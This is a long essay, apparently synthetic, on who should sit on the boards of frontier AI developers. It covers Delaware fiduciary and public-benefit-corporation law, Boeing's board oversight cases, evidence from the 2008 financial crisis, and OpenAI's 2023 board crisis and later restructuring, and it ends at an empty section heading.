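# Who should sit on the boards of frontier AI developers: independent directors, representatives and decisions that last for decades

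## What a board does and who can sit on it

A board of directors holds final authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, approves strategy and can dismiss the people who run the company. Directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually serve for a few years, but some of what they approve, such as the release of a powerful model, may affect people for decades. Most of those people own no shares and have no say in who sits on the board.

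Pension funds, German manufacturers and nuclear waste funds have already had to choose whether board seats should go to outside professionals with good judgement, to people who speak for those with something at stake, or to some of each. Comparing them with AI developers takes some knowledge of the basic rules. The rules here come mostly from Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated and which the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes as a leading place for companies to incorporate.

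### What the board decides, and who elects it

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter starts from the rule that the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The law textbook Open Casebook explains that shareholders, though they own the company, don't run it. They elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, and the board decides the rest.

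In practice, a board makes only a few decisions itself and leaves daily operations to managers. The board's decisions include long-term business plans and the hiring and firing of executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, an explanation of the law on the state's website. At an AI developer, managers would probably set prices and pick launch dates, while the board would decide who is chief executive, how much money goes into the next generation of models, and what degree of danger would stop a release. Directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or outside experts, but it also expects them to read those reports critically.

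Directors normally stand for election every year. A company's charter, its founding document, can instead divide the board into up to three classes and put one class up for election each year. With three classes, each director serves three years. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time without giving a reason, but if the board is divided into classes, they usually need cause.

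Two other provisions matter for AI developers. The charter can give some of the board's powers to someone else. It can also let one class of shares elect its own directors, with their own terms and extra votes, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A company that wanted a director for its workers could issue such a class to a workers' trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board through a special class of shares.

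### Independent directors and representative directors

An independent director is a board member who has no job, large business tie or close family tie at the company, and who holds the seat because of skill and judgement. A particular group, such as workers or pension members, chooses a representative director, often from its own ranks. The same person can be both, since a union might well elect a retired engineer who has never worked for the company.

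Representative directors are common in American start-ups. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms insist on board seats because their investments are risky. Through those seats they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, pay, budgets and decisions such as whether to sell the company. AI developers that grew with venture funding are therefore used to directors who come from a group with a stake in the company, and the dispute is over which groups should have such seats.

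A representative director is chosen by a group, which may also be able to end the director's time on the board, but the director usually owes a legal duty of loyalty to the whole organisation. In Delaware, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever chose them. Under the Delaware Code, when somebody has a personal interest in a deal, the fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not by itself evidence that the director has a conflict.

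Suppose a company has three plants and nine directors, one of whom the workers elect. Managers propose to close the oldest plant, which employs 400 people and loses $20 million a year. The other eight directors split evenly, so the worker director has the deciding vote. The workers who elected her want her to vote against closure. Her legal duty is to vote for what she honestly believes is best for the company, which may well be closure if the losses are preventing investment in the other two plants.

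She is still more than a messenger with an awkward job. She may know that the plant's engineers proposed a cheap repair that never reached the board, or that the savings estimate omits the cost of training new people elsewhere. If this convinces her that closure would hurt the company, she can vote no in good conscience. She can't vote no simply because the people who elected her would lose their jobs. (If her own job is at the plant, she has a personal stake as well, and a careful board would ask her to sit the vote out.)

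This rule is much easier to state than to enforce. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. A director who follows her group's line and offers a respectable business reason will rarely have to defend it before a judge, but she will have to answer to the people who elected her. The same is true of a venture investor's director who votes on a sale that would pay his fund handsomely and leave the staff's shares worth little. How much the duty to the whole organisation restrains either director depends on how each group fills its seat and how easily it can take the seat back.

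### Duties to people and duties to a purpose

The duty in that example is a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Care means making informed decisions, so directors need to review the relevant information and get expert advice where they need it. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, and a charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness.

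A charter can't do the same for disloyalty. Directors must act in good faith for the company and not for themselves, and they can't make the company break the law to earn money. Loyalty also includes the duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. This duty became important in the litigation over Boeing.

Some fiduciaries act for particular people, and others serve a purpose. A pension trustee acts for named members, who have entitlements and can sue if the trustees squander the money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design that trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit a particular set of people. A purpose can cover people whom nobody could list, including people not yet born. But a purpose trust has no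 beneficiaries who can sue, so its drafters have to give that right to somebody else. Anthropic's trust gives it to the company and to groups of its long-standing stockholders.

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, raises the same difficulty inside an ordinary board. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit that its charter names. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. (OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety and security issues, on which its company directors may consider only the mission.)

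The balancing requirement covers affected parties, meaning everyone whose life the company's decisions change, shareholders or not, but the law does not let them enforce it. A PBC director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. A user or neighbour with a good grievance about the balance therefore has no claim under this law. The limit is understandable, since a company whose products reach everyone would otherwise answer in court to everyone.

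Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion of stock. If the company lists on a national exchange, the threshold falls to 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so the same company's shareholders would need only one five-thousandth as much. A group of worried citizens could raise $2 million, but they would have to sue as shareholders and meet the usual conditions for such suits. For example, a plaintiff who sues on the company's behalf must have already held shares when the board acted.

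Even then they would probably lose. A director's decision about the balance satisfies their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Hardly any decision about releasing an AI model would fail that test. The Delaware Code also requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, how it measures them and how well it has done. The company doesn't have to publish this report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

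PBC status therefore mainly permits directors to give weight to people outside the company, and protects those who do. It does very little to make other directors do the same. The choice of directors matters more at a PBC because they face so little outside pressure once seated.

### Who counts as independent after 2025

Delaware's legislature rewrote part of the law on director independence in March 2025. The year before, the state's Supreme Court had held in a case about Match Group that a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder could avoid a full review of its fairness only if both the directors without a conflict and a majority of the minority shareholders approved it. Under the new law, either approval is enough unless the deal takes the company private, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains.

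The legislature also made it harder to challenge a director's independence. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts now presume that the director has no conflict in a deal to which he or she is not a party. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The presumption is available to an AI developer only once it lists its shares.

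The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new protections for deals with controlling shareholders on February 27, 2026, as Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues report in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*. In June a judge of the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, applied the presumption for the first time. She held that it covers questions of independence generally, and that shared board seats and investments with a company's founder were not enough to overcome it, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144* by Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues.

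The two founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, were about to lose their voting majority, so the board formed a committee of three directors to consider a new share structure that would preserve the founders' control. According to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*, one committee member had attended a founder's wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with him and his in-laws. Another had taught both founders at Harvard and stayed at the same founder's home in Lisbon. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster still accepted that the directors were independent. But on October 16, 2026, he temporarily blocked the deal because he thought the plaintiffs could probably show that the committee had not acted in good faith.

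Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, object that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing wrongdoing, which courts must assess director by director, and that Laster inferred it from "disconnected scraps". They have precedents on their side, but their description of the evidence seems ungenerous. Committee members and founders had used self-deleting messages despite warnings that a lawsuit was likely, and the committee pursued a single structure after one founder said he "loved" it. Laster certified an appeal on November 3, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists the questions, which were unsettled as of that month: whether the older test of good faith still applies, and whether courts should judge directors one by one or as a group.

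Anyone who relies on the label "independent" should worry that a director can pass the legal test and still go on holiday as a founder's guest. When an AI developer announces that most of its directors are independent, outsiders learn something about those directors' jobs and contracts but little about their friendships.

### Why decades are hard

This law allows directors to take a long view. Long-term strategy is explicitly part of the board's job, and the business judgment rule protects patient decisions as readily as hasty ones. Taking a long view is difficult because of the position directors are in.

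Directors serve short terms. A board with three-year terms faces ten rounds of elections in thirty years. Some directors win re-election and stay a long time, but none can count on being there when the consequences of their decisions arrive, and a majority of shareholders can usually replace them sooner if results disappoint.

Costs also tend to come before benefits. If a board delays a model by six months for more testing, the lost revenue appears in this year's accounts, but the accounts never record a disaster that the testing prevented. Standard financial discounting gives future losses even less weight. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year values a $1 billion loss thirty years away at about $57 million today, and will rationally refuse to spend more than that to prevent it. The company may not count losses that fall on outsiders at all.

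The people who will be harmed later by a board's decisions have no vote on who its directors are. Some are alive now but own no shares, and a company could in principle give them a board seat and a way to choose who fills it. People not yet born can't elect anyone, and they can't object to whoever claims to speak for them.

Finally, some mistakes are permanent. The next board can replace a chief executive who fails, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can't recall the copies. Short terms for directors are tolerable in ordinary companies in large part because mistakes can be corrected, and that isn't possible where the stakes are highest.

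It isn't obvious which kind of director copes better with all this. Independent directors have fewer reasons to favour the present, but they may have little personal stake in 2050 and few people to answer to if they get it wrong. Representatives have someone to answer to, but those people's interests may be as short-term as a shareholder's. The 400 workers at the old plant, for example, want to have their jobs next year. Which mix of the two supports sound decisions over decades? How should a company fill the representative seats, and what keeps them from being captured or abolished? Which older institutions are similar enough to an AI developer for their experience to be relevant?

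## Boards of independent directors: Boeing and the banks of 2008

The simplest way to fill a board is to appoint accomplished outsiders and leave out representatives. Boeing had such a board when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Its directors included the chief executives of the drug maker Amgen and the utility Duke Energy, a former head of Continental Airlines, a retired admiral, a former US trade representative and the former ambassador Caroline Kennedy. Boeing's chief executive was the only company manager on the board.

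### What reached Boeing's directors

Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. They had first used a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect company records, so much of their complaint came from Boeing's own minutes and emails. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true, and the case never went to trial, so no court decided whether they were.

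According to Zurn's 2021 opinion, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. The board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers did not have to report safety problems to it. Boeing had an internal group that reviewed safety, and employees did complain, but there was no regular way for the group or the complaints to reach the directors. Managers reported to the board mainly about production, cost and sales.

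Boeing's chief executive took a week to write to the board about the first crash, of a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018. The directors held their first call about it on November 23, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they discussed an internal investigation and decided to wait for the regulators to finish theirs. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. In April the board set up a committee to examine how the company designed and built its aircraft.

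In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that Zurn had ruled on a partial record. The objection is fair, since minutes leave out much of what directors say to each other. But it's hard to believe that a board could have discussed safety regularly and left so little trace. The directors settled two months after the ruling.

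Under the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to have an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and different people as chair and chief executive. A new internal safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and the committee.

These directors knew how to run large companies, but they had no regular way to learn about the safety of the aircraft, and they seem not to have noticed.

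### The duty of oversight

The shareholders relied on the duty of oversight, which Delaware lawyers usually call the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees had paid doctors for referrals. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting central risks to the board, or by having one and knowingly ignoring what they learn from it. In the most extreme cases, they breach it by deliberately having the company break the law for profit.

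For years hardly any of these claims survived a motion to dismiss. Then a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream made many people ill and killed three (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit because it read their complaint as being about how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not whether one existed. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

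According to JD Supra, the Supreme Court noted that Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing from managers about food safety and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal rules on monitoring food safety, but that didn't show that the directors themselves were monitoring it. The Boeing ruling followed two years later. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places it in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

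Most claims still fail, partly because the harm is to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to sue without asking the board have to give specific facts showing that too many directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors would probably be liable themselves.

They must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence isn't enough. Directors who tried to set up a reasonable reporting system and paid attention to it have met the duty, however badly things turned out.

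The courts distinguish business risk from legal risk, and directors have wide discretion over how much danger to accept within the law. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) quotes an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

This distinction limits what the duty can do at an AI developer. If a statute requires a certain safety test and the directors do nothing after learning that managers are skipping it, they face a serious risk of liability. But if no law limits how dangerous a model may be at release, approving a risky release is a business decision, which the business judgment rule probably protects. The duty pushes a board to set up reporting on its central risks but does little to constrain what the board then decides.

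### Boeing's second board

Boeing's reforms are an unusual test of whether better information is enough. By 2022 the company had the board that critics of the old one had wanted. The board discussed safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee consisted of independent directors with extensive experience in fields such as engineering, aviation and safety, and met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received regular reports on manufacturing risks, in-flight incidents, repairs to faulty work and a programme for employees to raise concerns.

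On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier with defective rivets, and to repair the rivets, Boeing's workers had removed four bolts and opened the door plug. Nobody on the factory crew that day had experience with door plugs. They closed it without putting the bolts back, without an inspection and without a record that they had taken the bolts out.

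The new committee met within a day and later inspected the factory, a marked change from Boeing's response to the Lion Air crash. But the Federal Aviation Administration's audit found 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement it signed after the two crashes.

Three public pension funds sued, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. The funds had listed 95 pages of warnings that the directors had received about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft and missing records. Zurn held that many of the warnings concerned business risks, that others were unrelated to the door plug, and that managers had been working on the rest. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm defended the directors, report that the dismissal is final for the whole case.

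One of the warnings seems more serious than the ruling suggests. Boeing's workers sometimes stamped manufacturing steps as complete when they were not. Managers gave the directors figures on how often this happened, along with training plans and analyses of the causes. In 2023 they reported that the rate had been "steady" since 2021 and that their efforts had yet to produce meaningful improvement. Zurn read this as a problem that managers were handling. A director with a background in manufacturing might reasonably have asked why those efforts had not worked, and whether Boeing should slow production until the rate fell.

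Her decision still seems legally right. If courts treated every detailed safety report as proof of guilt, directors would soon ask for fewer reports. The case is more discouraging as evidence about boards, because an independent, experienced and well-briefed board did not prevent the accident, though it may have prevented others that we can't count. Most of what the board knew came from managers, who also chose how to describe it. In April 2023, for example, they marked three risks to the production schedule in yellow and told the board that the target rate was "proceeding with manageable risk".

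### Independent boards in the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 is more useful for judging boards than one company's accident, because it hit hundreds of boards at about the same time. After a single accident, it's always possible to find fault with the company's board.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that large financial firms with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. They studied 296 firms in 30 countries, comparing each board's independence in December 2006 with the firm's stock return from January 2007 to September 2008. They adjusted for the firm's size, debt, industry, country and stock return in 2006.

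The obvious explanation is that independent directors had encouraged managers to gamble. Erkens and colleagues tested this with two measures of risk before the crisis, the expected chance of default and the volatility of the share price, and found no sign that firms with more independent boards had taken more of it. (Firms with more institutional shareholders had.)

Once the crisis began, however, firms with more independent boards raised more capital by selling shares. Selling shares at crisis prices costs existing shareholders money but makes creditors more likely to be repaid. When firms announced these sales, their share prices fell, and so did the cost of insuring their debt against default. When the researchers excluded the firms that had raised capital, the link between board independence and losses was no longer statistically significant.

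So the boards that look worst by stock returns may have done what the public would have wanted. Firms that raised more capital were less likely than similar firms to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, although they did no better afterwards. A study that measured costs to taxpayers might well have ranked the boards in the opposite order. Stock returns are a poor measure of an AI developer's board, because the developer's largest risks fall on people who own no shares.

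The results also don't prove that independence caused any of this. Banks didn't choose their directors at random, and a bank that expected to need respectability with regulators might have recruited more outsiders and also raised capital sooner. Because the crisis was an outside shock, falling returns are less likely to have shaped the boards, but the banks could still have differed in other ways. Studies also disagree. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, cite a study by Cornett and colleagues of about 300 American banks, in which those with more independent boards performed better.

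American banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed better before the crisis, then did worse during it. Minton, Taillard and Williamson reported this in a study published in 2014, which Aebi and colleagues summarise from an earlier version. The finding casts doubt on the idea that bank boards failed because their directors didn't understand banking, and that more expertise would solve the problem.

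This is also a correlation, and it may arise because banks that plan to trade complicated securities have good reason to recruit directors who understand them. But it also fits the explanation that experts were comfortable with risks that would have frightened a layman, and that shareholders were happy with the results until 2007. Expertise helps directors pursue whatever goals they already have. If an AI developer fills its board with people who understand the technology and are eager to see it advance, they may approve risks that a cautious amateur would reject.

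### Independence and the cost of information

Outside banking, independent boards seem to make little difference to company performance. In 2002 Bhagat and Black published a study of 934 large American companies, which compared the balance of independent directors and insiders on each board with the company's profitability, market value and stock returns over several years. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors afterwards, but there was no evidence that this helped.

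That first result makes it hard to tell whether outsiders affect a company's performance. If struggling companies recruit outsiders, a simple comparison will make the outsiders look responsible for the struggle. Bhagat and Black tried to deal with this by looking at performance in later years, but a company in decline may keep declining whoever sits on its board.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found a better way to separate the two. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, American law and stock exchange rules required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. Some companies already had them, while others had to bring in outsiders. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how outsiders affect a company that did not choose to recruit them.

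On average, outside directors had very little effect on company performance. Performance improved when they joined the board of a company that outsiders could learn about easily, but got worse when the company was hard to learn about. The researchers judged this difficulty by how many stock analysts followed the company, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed and how wrong those forecasts turned out to be.

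The companies that had to change may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they did afterwards, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. It's still the best of these studies for telling cause from correlation. Its result makes sense, because an outsider who can't find out what is going on takes up a seat and other people's time, and may overrule those who know better.

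In 2007, Adams and Ferreira offered a reason why a chief executive might withhold information from the board. In their model, the board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He knows things about the company that the directors don't, and his aims differ somewhat from the shareholders'. If he shares what he knows, the directors can give him better advice, but they can also see more clearly when to overrule him. He decides how much to tell them by weighing the better advice against the loss of control.

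Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer has a worrying test report on a new model. Good advice on it would be worth $10 million to him through his shares, but he would lose $40 million if the board cancelled the launch. Assume that directors who don't see the report will let the launch go ahead. A friendly board that saw it would cancel one time in ten, which would cost him $4 million on average, so he shows it the report. A stricter board would cancel half the time, which would cost him $20 million on average, so he withholds it.

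The break-even point is a 25% chance of cancellation, below which the directors are informed but lenient and above which they are strict but uninformed. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendlier to management is sometimes better for shareholders. They added that the trade-off disappears if one body advises management and another monitors it, roughly as in German companies.

This is a model, not a finding, and real chief executives have other reasons to be candid, such as fear of what happens when a hidden report comes out. But most people who have had a boss will recognise what the model describes.

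### Boards that can't judge the technology

Outsiders find frontier AI about as hard to judge as anything a company makes. The developer's own staff run many of the tests, specialists disagree about what the results mean, and a model can behave differently in use than in testing. If the pattern that Duchin and his colleagues found holds here, a board of distinguished outsiders who rely only on managers' briefings could do more harm than good. It may not hold, because they measured how hard it was to predict profits, and judging whether a model is dangerous is a different skill.

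AI developers don't need friendly boards of insiders, because a company can spend money to make it easier for independent directors to get information. It can recruit directors who understand the technology, give them their own technical staff, and have the head of safety report to them directly. Boeing did some of this after 2021, and OpenAI has a board committee that can require the company to halt a model release.

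Direct reporting has the best evidence behind it. Aebi and colleagues collected data on 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and return on equity in the crisis. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. The researchers also looked at arrangements such as a dedicated risk committee or a seat for the risk officer on the executive board, and most of these showed no significant relation to performance. (Cautious banks may be the kind that gives a risk officer direct access in the first place, so part of the effect may belong to the caution.)

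A direct line to the board also at least partly solves the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model. If the head of safety sends the worrying report straight to the directors, the chief executive can't withhold it, and the board can be both strict and informed. But he may still decide her pay, her budget and whether she keeps her job, so an AI developer that wants this to work should probably let the board hire and dismiss her rather than him.

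Even then, some important information may never get into a report. In December 2023, a month before the door plug blew off, Boeing's managers told the safety committee that employees had raised fewer concerns that year than the year before. That could have meant that there were fewer problems or that employees were afraid to speak. The pension funds alleged that Boeing had retaliated against whistleblowers, but not that the directors knew about those cases. A director elected by the people who build the aircraft might have heard about them in conversation with coworkers.

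## OpenAI: from the 2023 board to the Foundation's safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. On November 17, 2023, that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later he returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

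### The board that dismissed Altman

The board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority against Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat, and the staff had elected none of the members.

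OpenAI's 2023 board had unusual legal freedom to disregard profit. At the time, the charitable mission came before profit and the nonprofit had management-level control of the business, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, so angering investors was not in itself a breach of those duties.

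The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Soon 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter asking for Altman and Brockman back, according to Gizmodo. Sutskever apologised and signed it too. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed hard for Altman's return.

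Neither group had a vote, but the staff could credibly threaten to leave. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees' knowledge or in assets that needed them to run, so the board would have had little left to govern if 96% of the workforce had gone. If the directors had held firm and the staff had moved to Microsoft together, much the same work would have continued under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission, so giving in may by then have been the best remaining option for the mission.

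A director elected by the staff could probably have warned the other directors how employees would react to Altman's dismissal, which might have led them to prepare a better explanation or drop the plan. But she might also have warned Altman, and even Sutskever, who worked with the staff every day, evidently misjudged them. Staff at AI developers usually hold shares or something similar, so a staff director would also bring some of the investors' concerns to the board. Those concerns would have made a reversal less likely, mainly by making the dismissal itself less likely.

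Stokel-Walker reports that an outside review later found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. The Decoder's summary that a law firm cleared Altman seems too strong, since a finding about the directors' motives doesn't settle whether he had been candid with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, sees the episode differently. He told Fortune (2024) that the three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and that he had been worried about the company's culture before then. His account and the review's can both be true, since the directors may have acted over trust and the board may still have ended up with fewer people who worried about safety. Trust and safety are also hard to separate completely, because a board that can't trust its chief executive can't oversee safety well. People still dispute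 exactly what Altman had failed to tell the directors.

### A commission without power and two officials with it

OpenAI's first attempt at a board-level safety body was not very independent. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the company created it in May 2024, after breaking up a team that worked on controlling future AI systems. Its members were Altman, three other directors and a number of company insiders, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). Because Altman was also the chief executive, the committee could advise him but could hardly overrule him.

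In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a PBC and run itself, while the nonprofit would hire staff and give money to health care, education and science. The nonprofit would then have had no more say over safety than any other minority shareholder.

While regulators were reviewing this plan, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's work. In April 2025 it named the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and several others as advisers, with Daniel Zingale, who had advised California governors of both parties, as convener. The commission was to gather communities' views on the problems OpenAI's philanthropy could address. Zingale told Click2Houston (2025) that he was interested in putting AI's power "in the hands of everyday people". Leaders of California nonprofits, who wanted the state to halt the restructuring, praised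 the advisers but called the commission "a calculated distraction".

The critics had a point about the timing. As Fortune (2025) explained, OpenAI needed to show that its nonprofit was a working charity while it was arguing that the nonprofit should give up control. But in July 2025 the advisers concluded that OpenAI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that a nonprofit should keep control, according to AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025).

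By then OpenAI no longer needed the advice, having dropped its original plan in May. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The commission spoke for communities that AI would affect, but OpenAI had picked its members and could ignore them, whereas the attorneys general could go to court.

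Their authority comes from charity law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and Jennings's office takes OpenAI's to be "all of humanity". PBC law leaves open who can enforce a duty owed to everyone, and charity law gives that role to the attorneys general. It's slightly odd for officials elected by the voters of two American states to represent all of humanity, but they have staff, legal powers and no shares in OpenAI.

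### What OpenAI agreed to

The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares in the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and Delaware's are similar.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These rights come from a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. The Foundation must tell the California attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to weaken these rights, which gives the state time to sue but no automatic veto.

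Other shareholders also have some power over the company's board. Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that a two-thirds vote can remove directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove a director for excessive caution but couldn't install their own.

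On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against other interests as PBC law normally requires. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales and make it slightly less likely that criminals use the model to attack hospitals. Directors of an ordinary PBC could decide that the delay isn't worth $2 billion, but OpenAI's directors can't give the lost sales any weight for the shareholders' sake.

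The directors might still reach the same decision. A director can sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes money. The $2 billion would then be a means to the mission. The duty therefore bars directors from approving a risky release for the money itself, but they could still approve it because the money would serve the mission, and a court would struggle to tell which reason had persuaded them.

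The duty also covers only some decisions. It applies to everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, and to the company board's decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly extending to other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws this important boundary.

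The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the company's board can't abolish it. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even if the model is below OpenAI's own danger thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is public.

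### The same people on both boards

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but cannot sit on the company's. When the new structure took effect, every other Foundation director sat on both boards. The states required at least one Foundation director besides Kolter to be off the company's board within a year.

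OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". The worry is reasonable, since two boards with different members could block each other for months, and OpenAI already went through a fight between directors and the company in 2023. But the overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to dismiss company directors who neglect the mission, because the Foundation's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves.

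Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training about their separate duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training may well be good, but it's unlikely to make someone who approved a launch as a company director reassess it impartially as a Foundation director.

Even a director who serves only the Foundation has some reason to want the company to grow. Not For Private Gain (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price after a cancelled launch would cost the Foundation about $10 billion. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its directors don't get this money, but they may want the Foundation to have it to help cure diseases. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says of the directors on both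 boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," though she thinks the new structure protects the mission better than earlier proposals did.

A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. By September 2026 Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at that time, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora is a large OpenAI customer. Another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, founded a firm that is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

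OpenAI describes all its directors except Altman as independent. Under a narrow definition, which asks only whether someone works for the company, that's accurate. It's less convincing under the broader test in the agreement, which also excludes relationships that could compromise a director's judgement. A customer's chief executive might lose a useful product if a release stops. (He might also be the first to complain if the product is unsafe.)

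### From a safety test to a release

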